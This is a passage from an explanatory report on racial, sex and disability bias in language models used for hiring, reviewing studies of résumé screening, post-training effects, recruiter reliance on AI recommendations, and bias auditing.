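In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of short candidate profiles for real American job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for profiles with White names. In a field experiment with applications to 108 large companies, the gap was 1.6 percentage points.

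Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for either race or sex. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that period generally favoured White men.

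Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had language models choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé explicitly stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Across 20 post-trained models, the odds of being chosen were 13% higher for women, 8% higher for Black candidates and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for otherwise identical rivals. These effects are modest; with 13% higher odds, a woman is chosen about 53 times out of 100.

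Wang and colleagues compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 experiments. In those experiments, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, disabled applicants got 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants, and women got 4% more than men. The models reversed the usual racial gap and reduced the disability penalty without removing it.

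Other tests have had different results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias in four models when they varied names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They used 210 résumés, so they may have missed a gap of a point or two. They also cite a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to applicants with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names.

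### Does bias in pretraining carry through?

Stereotypes that a model picks up from its pretraining text might reappear in every task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, an early language model. They trained it further to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before this training, they measured how strongly the model associated "she" or "he" with each of 28 occupations. Afterwards, they measured how often it correctly identified each occupation for women and for men.

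Reducing the first kind of bias hardly changed the second. After the researchers had weakened the model's stereotypes, it was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The gaps were much the same in a version with no pretraining. The biographies used for the extra training explained most of the difference between occupations.

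But balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation didn't help the pretrained model either. Steed and colleagues point out that this changes how often words occur together without changing what the sentences mean.

An employer that uses a general-purpose model supplies no such extra training data, so the closest equivalent is the developer's post-training. The comparison is loose because RoBERTa was much smaller than today's models and only sorted texts into categories.

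Steed and colleagues' other task suggests how filtering could cause representation bias. They trained models to detect abusive comments, and these models wrongly flagged many harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as those containing the word "gay". Suppose a developer cleans its pretraining text with a similar filter, which discards 1% of harmless pages in general but 20% of harmless pages in which gay people describe their lives. The remaining text would underrepresent those accounts, probably the blunt ones more than the formal ones. Steed and colleagues studied comment moderation, so their results don't show how much such a filter would affect hiring.

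### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of post-training by comparing ten post-trained models with their base versions. The table converts their results into how many times out of 100 a model would choose the candidate over an otherwise identical rival.

| Candidate | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| Black, against White | 50.5 | 52.4 |
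| Disabled, against not disabled | 49.1 | 47.8 |

Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. But the base models had barely responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications, and post-training also made the weight of each qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to the weight of a year of education, the disability penalty shrank and the other two effects grew by at most half. Much of the "amplification" in the paper's title therefore comes from the models responding more strongly to résumés in general.

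Disabled candidates still fared worst, and Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. Of 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% race and 5.8% gender. The difference was larger in examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

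This could be representation bias, but the researchers did not retrain the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty would disappear. The examples were answers for Olmo-3 to imitate, not comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, so the study also doesn't show what training on human preferences contributes by itself.

### Why "the model repeats history" is not enough

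GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, as a model that simply repeated employers' past decisions would, but most later models did not. Even before post-training, the base models in Wang and colleagues' study leaned very slightly towards Black candidates. One likely reason is that pretraining text contains more than hiring decisions, including equality laws, news about discrimination lawsuits and companies' promises to recruit more widely.

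Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and that later versions came closer to it. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it. Wang and colleagues found that post-trained models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, which may also contribute. Some human evaluators do the same when they assume that a person had to overcome more obstacles to gain them, though it is unknown whether that assumption is accurate.

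If raters reward answers that sound fair, and a model learns to favour certain groups as a result, this is measurement bias, because the raters' approval was a poor proxy for fair judgement. Gao and colleagues regard a gap between groups in either direction as unequal treatment. An employer that wanted to make up for past exclusion would have to choose to do so, but this gap came with the model, and its size changed with details such as the company description.

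The disability penalty runs in the same direction as employers' past behaviour. Stereotypes in the pretraining text could explain it, but so could a shortage of examples in post-training, so the direction of a gap isn't enough to identify its source.

Historical bias can also cause harm when a model passes all of these tests, because matched applications can't detect it. At the laboratory company, a language model that ignored sex and selected everyone with the certificate would still select men at twice the rate of women.

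### The prompt and the cover letter

An employer that screens applicants with a language model defines a good applicant in the prompt, rather than in the label it would use to train its own model. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" in Meta's description had caused the gaps. They removed all such phrases, but gaps of similar size remained, so an employer can't rely on reading its prompt to find the words responsible.

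The form of the answer also affects a model's judgements. Roy and colleagues gave models résumés with known differences in qualifications and asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected the differences better than pass-or-fail answers. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one they chose. Randomising the order would spread that error evenly across groups, but listing applicants by date or surname might not.

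Applicants now use language models as well, which adds a measurement problem. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and had nine of those models score them from 1 to 10. When the models judged the letter alone, a candidate scored 0.45 points above their own average with a letter by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.53 points below it with one by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop. Some models also favoured their own writing.

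The differences shrank when the scoring model also saw the candidate's CV, but they could still change who got through. The researchers gave the 25 strongest candidates for a job letters from one model and 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, the choice of writing model pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates below weaker ones. The cover letters, which were supposed to indicate something about the applicant, partly measured which software the applicant had used. The free models did worst with every scorer, so people who can't afford a subscription may lose out.

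### The recruiter who reads the result

Employers often keep a person in charge of the final choice as a safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people, who had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's.

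People chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or even-handed ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether or not the bias matched common racial stereotypes. When people took a test of unconscious associations before choosing, their selection of candidates who went against those stereotypes rose by 13%.

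The researchers had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so following the advice never meant choosing someone clearly worse. Recruiters might resist more if it did. But recruiters often choose between similarly qualified candidates, and the milder of the two levels of bias came from real models. Three language models that turn text into embeddings had matched résumés to job descriptions, and they preferred White candidates between 61% and 84% of the time, depending on the type of job and the groups compared. These are a different kind of model from those that favoured Black candidates in the tests above. The researchers made up the harsher level, at which the recommendations favoured one group every time. Wilson's team argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring human involvement don't deal with this problem.

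A model can also influence a recruiter without recommending anyone, through the way it summarizes résumés. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) compared models' summaries of résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex. Changing the race altered measurable features of the summaries in some cases, while changing the sex made almost no difference. Differences by race were most common for Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, where about 17% of the statistical tests found one.

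### When a language model writes the screening software

An employer may instead ask a language model to write a program that trains a conventional model on the employer's own records. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models tasks of this kind, using seven datasets on subjects such as employee performance and credit. Each prompt let the model choose from a list of features, which included protected attributes and irrelevant facts such as a person's favourite colour.

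The generated programs used a given protected attribute as a feature about 88% of the time, compared with about 59% when the models were asked for simple if-then rules instead. The models were selective about what they used. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of the useless facts. A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect. Forbidding protected attributes and asking the model to think step by step helped most, but programs that trained a model still used protected attributes more often than if-then rules did.

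Using a protected attribute is sometimes justified, as the oximeter example showed, but none of the programs that the researchers sampled and checked by hand did so to reduce bias. If the labels reflect prejudice, a model that is given an applicant's sex can reproduce that prejudice in full. Bui and colleagues didn't train models with the generated code, so they measured a risk of discrimination but not how large the discrimination would be.

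### Correcting decisions from outside

An employer that can't see inside a screening system can still change an applicant's protected attributes, run the application again and overrule any decision that changes. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tried this on a simple statistical model that stood in for an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to sort applications. The model was trained on the Adult census data, with high income as a substitute for being hired.

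At first, the model selected women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Overruling every changed decision raised the ratio to 0.449. For non-white people, the ratio rose from 0.386 to 0.582. Both ratios remained below the regulators' threshold of 0.80 because education and working hours also differed between groups, and the correction didn't change those features. The data can't show whether those differences are unjust.

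The correction narrowed the gap mostly because fewer men were selected. It changed 8.0% of all decisions, with 0.9% going from rejection to acceptance and 7.1% from acceptance to rejection. This would cut the share of people selected from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model itself. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that separated, for instance, male from female candidates. If men averaged 3 along that direction and women averaged 1, the correction would set everyone to 2. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, including the one with college names, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The correction requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell use of a model over the internet generally don't provide.

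### What an employer can trace

An employer can find out whether its own system reacts to a name by testing it with its real prompt and enough applications. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. With a model like that, a test of 200 pairs would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, too wide to detect the actual gap of 2.12 points. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 9,000 pairs.

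The employer can also change one thing at a time to learn whether the company description, the order of the résumés or the form of the answer affects the gap. It can hide the model's recommendations from a random half of its recruiters to see how much recruiters rely on them. It can have independent experts rate a sample of applicants to check whether the model's scores reflect the skills the job needs.

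None of this shows whether a gap began in pretraining, filtering or post-training. If the developer has released the base model, researchers can measure the effect of post-training as a whole, as Wang and colleagues did. Tracing the gap to particular examples requires the training data, and proving that those examples caused it would require retraining the model without them.

Many employers know even less, because they buy a finished product. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes systems in which one company's software extracts facts from résumés, another's ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off. Parts that seem harmless separately can discriminate when combined. For example, the first program might accurately record a career break as 12 months without work, and the second might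 rank people by their experience over the past two years. Many mothers would then fall below the cut-off, even though neither company would find a fault in its own product.

The employer is still usually legally responsible. New York City has required employers to get yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it requires nothing of the companies that sell the tools, which can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

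They also point out that suppliers update their software continually, so a yearly audit may describe a system that no longer exists. An employer that keeps its test applications can run them again after each update. If a gap appears and the employer hasn't changed its prompt or settings, the supplier's update is probably the cause, even if the supplier won't say what changed.
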